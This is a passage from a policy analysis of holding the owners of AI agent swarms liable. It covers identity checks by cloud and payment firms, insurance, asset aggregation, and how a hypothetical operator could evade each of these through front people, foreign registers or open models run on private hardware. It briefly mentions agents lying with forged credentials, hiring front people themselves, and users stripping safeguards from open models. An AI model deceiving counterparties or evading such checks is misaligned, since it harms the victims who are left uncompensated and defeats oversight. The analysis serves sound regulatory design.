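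Under the proposal, cloud providers would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses. If the customer was a company, providers would also collect these details for anyone who owned at least 25 percent of it or had substantial control. Providers could choose how to verify identities, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who each foreign customer and foreign beneficial owner was. If verification failed, they could refuse the account or monitor it more closely. BIS compared the scheme to the customer checks that other industries already make.

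The proposal would not require cloud providers to verify American customers. If Hale were a foreigner who owned a Delaware LLC, the provider would have to verify him as the LLC's beneficial owner. But if Marta Lind, an American, falsely claimed to own the LLC, the provider would have to record her details but not check them. The proposal also excludes American providers' foreign subsidiaries. It covers services that let customers run software they choose, so a business that sells access to a finished agent might fall outside it.

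The think tank ITIF supported the aim in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but thought the proposed solutions would be ineffective. Some respondents to an earlier consultation had warned that capable hackers would get round identity checks, and others had warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the proposal as still being processed, while AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists it as not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing the original basis for the reports on AI training.

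Attention has since moved to China's use of American chips. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. The export rule that took effect in November goes further. BIS (2026) said when announcing it that companies should not be able to get around chip restrictions by renting computing in third countries.

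The November rule is a useful model for counting related operations together. As Morrison Foerster explain, its restriction on data centres that serve Chinese companies and their subsidiaries applies only above a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips and covers the combined computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those that share work and data as a single whole. A Chinese company therefore can't stay below the limit by dividing its work among subsidiaries or linked sites, though it might by using unconnected ones. The rule would not affect Hale, because 100 agents need far less computing power than that.

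### Checks at payment

A payment firm is well placed to notice that one person owns many agents, because the money eventually has to reach that person. But Hadfield and colleagues point out that the new payment protocols for agents mostly standardise agents' transactions and do nothing to stop an agent from accumulating money. A shop could approve each of Hale's 100 agents without learning that he owned them all.

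Hadfield and colleagues suggest limiting the kinds of transactions agents may make and creating procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They also warn that overly tight restrictions could drive agents to less regulated systems, especially cryptocurrencies. Their registry scheme leaves identity checks optional.

Arbel and colleagues give four reasons why voluntary checks won't be enough. Accident victims don't choose whom they deal with, so the hospital had no chance to ask Hale's agent for a credential. Some agents will lie, perhaps by presenting forged credentials or falsely claiming to belong to an A-corp. Some businesses prefer anonymous customers, because they are laundering money or buying illegal goods themselves. Others prefer not to ask, because a check costs money and may lose the sale, while a business that never asked can't be blamed for what it didn't know.

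The last reason may well matter most in everyday trade. In the email experiments described earlier, formation agents and banks often failed to ask for proper documents, though presumably few were helping criminals.

Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to present credentials and businesses to verify them. A lighter version would cover only finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and activities that can injure strangers, such as driving. But a duty to verify helps only indirectly with accidents. Hale's agent never asked to do business with the hospital, so the hospital would have had no occasion to check its credentials. A check by the agent's computing provider might have helped the hospital trace Hale, but only insurance or aggregation would have covered the hospital's loss.

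### A front person, a foreign register and a private computer

To get round these controls, Hale could hire front people, form his companies in a country that doesn't require them to disclose their owners, or download an open model and run it on his own computers.

| Control | Hired front people | Permissive foreign register | Open model on private hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Fails, because the record names the front | Fails if the register asks for no owner | Fails unless the agent has to identify itself |
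| Aggregation | Works if one front covers every agent, but probably not if each agent has its own | Works on assets that a court can reach | Works if somebody traces the agent |
| Gatekeeper duties | A passport check fails, but payment records may expose Hale | Works if gatekeepers refuse companies that can't show their owners | Computing checks fail, but payment firms and platforms can still check |
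| Insurance or capital per principal | Works, because each front needs the full minimum | Works if the insurer or capital is within reach | Fails unless someone refuses to deal with uninsured agents |

Front people undermine aggregation less than they undermine disclosure. If Marta Lind is listed as the owner of all 100 LLCs, the hospital doesn't know about Hale, but it can still claim against the whole $5 million because the companies have the same owner on paper. To prevent the companies' assets from being pooled, Hale would need many front people. If each charged $1,000 (an invented figure), a hundred would cost him $100,000. Any of them could also talk to the police or keep the $50,000 in their company.

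A required minimum is also harder to evade by splitting than a maximum. If the law capped spending by each principal's agents at $10,000 a day, Hale could spend $1 million a day through 100 fronts. If it required each principal to hold $2 million of capital, he would need $4 million for two fronts and $6 million for three, which is more than he has. Compulsory insurance would tie up less of his money, but he would still gain little from splitting, because each front would need a policy large enough to pay the hospital.

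Pearson concludes that any law that treats agents and humans differently will be hard to enforce, because an agent could also hire a front person itself. A duty that applies to every customer, human or not, would avoid this problem but would require checking many more people.

Controls that rely on what a company register contains mostly fail when the company is registered in a permissive foreign country. A bank can still refuse a company that won't prove who owns it, and a platform can still ask for insurance from an approved insurer. Pearson notes that companies have needed teams of lawyers to find the most favourable country, whereas a capable AI could do it with little effort. Gatekeepers such as banks and platforms should therefore expect more customers registered in permissive countries.

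The check that Pearson favours no longer works if Hale uses private hardware, because he no longer rents computing. Hadfield and colleagues would like developers to train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human has explicitly told them to use it, but Hale could probably undo that training in a model he has downloaded. Arbel and colleagues point to a version of one of OpenAI's published models from which users have removed most of the safeguards. Hale's bank can still check him if his clients pay by bank transfer. If they pay in cryptocurrency and nobody can trace the agent, none of the four controls would recover any money from him.

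In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar fund for harm caused by agents could pay the hospital even if nobody ever found Hale. Honest principals would bear the cost through their premiums, and the fund would not deter Hale.

### What honest users would pay

Gatekeeper checks burden small firms most, because much of the work is the same whatever a firm's size. BIS estimated that a manager would need about two weeks to design a cloud company's checks, and between half a week and two weeks for each update. A company with foreign resellers would need about three more weeks to help them comply. This work would take a much larger share of staff time at a reseller with two employees than at a large provider. The proposal would therefore let American resellers adopt their supplier's system. Hadfield and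 colleagues think that extending customer checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do well.

Aggregation would prevent some legitimate uses of separate companies. A lender that assessed only one of Hale's LLCs could lose money because of a break-in by another. Lawmakers could limit this problem by pooling assets only for victims who never chose to deal with the business. Hansmann and Kraakman drew a similar line when they proposed ending shareholders' limited liability for torts but not for contracts.

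Rules against splitting can also catch innocent people. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa, because she kept depositing less than $10,000 at a time. The government later returned the money without charging her with a crime, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures. A program that froze every group of similar-looking agents would make many more such mistakes. Freezes should therefore be short, and owners should be able to appeal them to a human.

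The cost of insurance depends on what the agents do. If each of Hale's agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $2 million of harm, the expected harm would be

100 × 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $200,000 a year

and an insurer would have to charge more than that. A household whose shopping agent had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10,000 of harm would add 10 cents a year, far less than it costs to issue a policy. (All these chances are invented.) It would make sense to exempt small users, but the law would have to set the exemption by the total activity of a principal's agents. Otherwise Hale would run 100 exempt agents.

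Insurance also has a reporting problem, because Hale could save about $180,000 a year by declaring ten agents instead of 100. An insurer could instead charge by how much computing the agents use, as some motor insurers charge by the mile, and get the figure from the computing provider. This would not work if Hale ran the agents on his own hardware. Pearson adds that premiums won't encourage care if an agent can shed its claims history by taking a new identity, so the history should follow the principal. Capital requirements that are too high can also push activity into less regulated places.

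Without insurance, strict liability could discourage people from using agents. Blycha and colleagues regard it as an open question whether anyone who deploys a swarm should be strictly liable for what it does. They argue that if the law imposes such liability, principals will need practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

### Which controls depend least on honesty

Ranked by how little they rely on Hale to tell the truth about himself, the controls come out as follows:

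1. **Insurance or capital per principal.** The victim gets paid even if the name on the policy is false, provided that the law stops the insurer from using the lie as a reason not to pay. The premium still depends partly on what Hale declares.
2. **Gatekeeper duties.** A payment firm can compare what Hale says with where the money goes. A computing provider can do something similar with his usage, but only if he rents his computing. A gatekeeper that looks only at a passport is little better than a register.
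3. **Aggregation.** It depends heavily on honesty if courts rely on a list of agents that Hale files, and much less if they can use keys and payments as evidence. Somebody still has to find that evidence.
4. **Disclosure alone.** It works if Hale names himself, and a competent front person defeats it.

The ranking would change if nobody enforced the insurance requirement, since Hale could go without a policy. Payment firms and platforms could enforce it by refusing to serve an agent without proof of cover. An insurer can confirm that cover without revealing the principal's name. Payment firms and platforms would be easier to supervise than millions of principals, because there are far fewer of them and they have businesses to lose.
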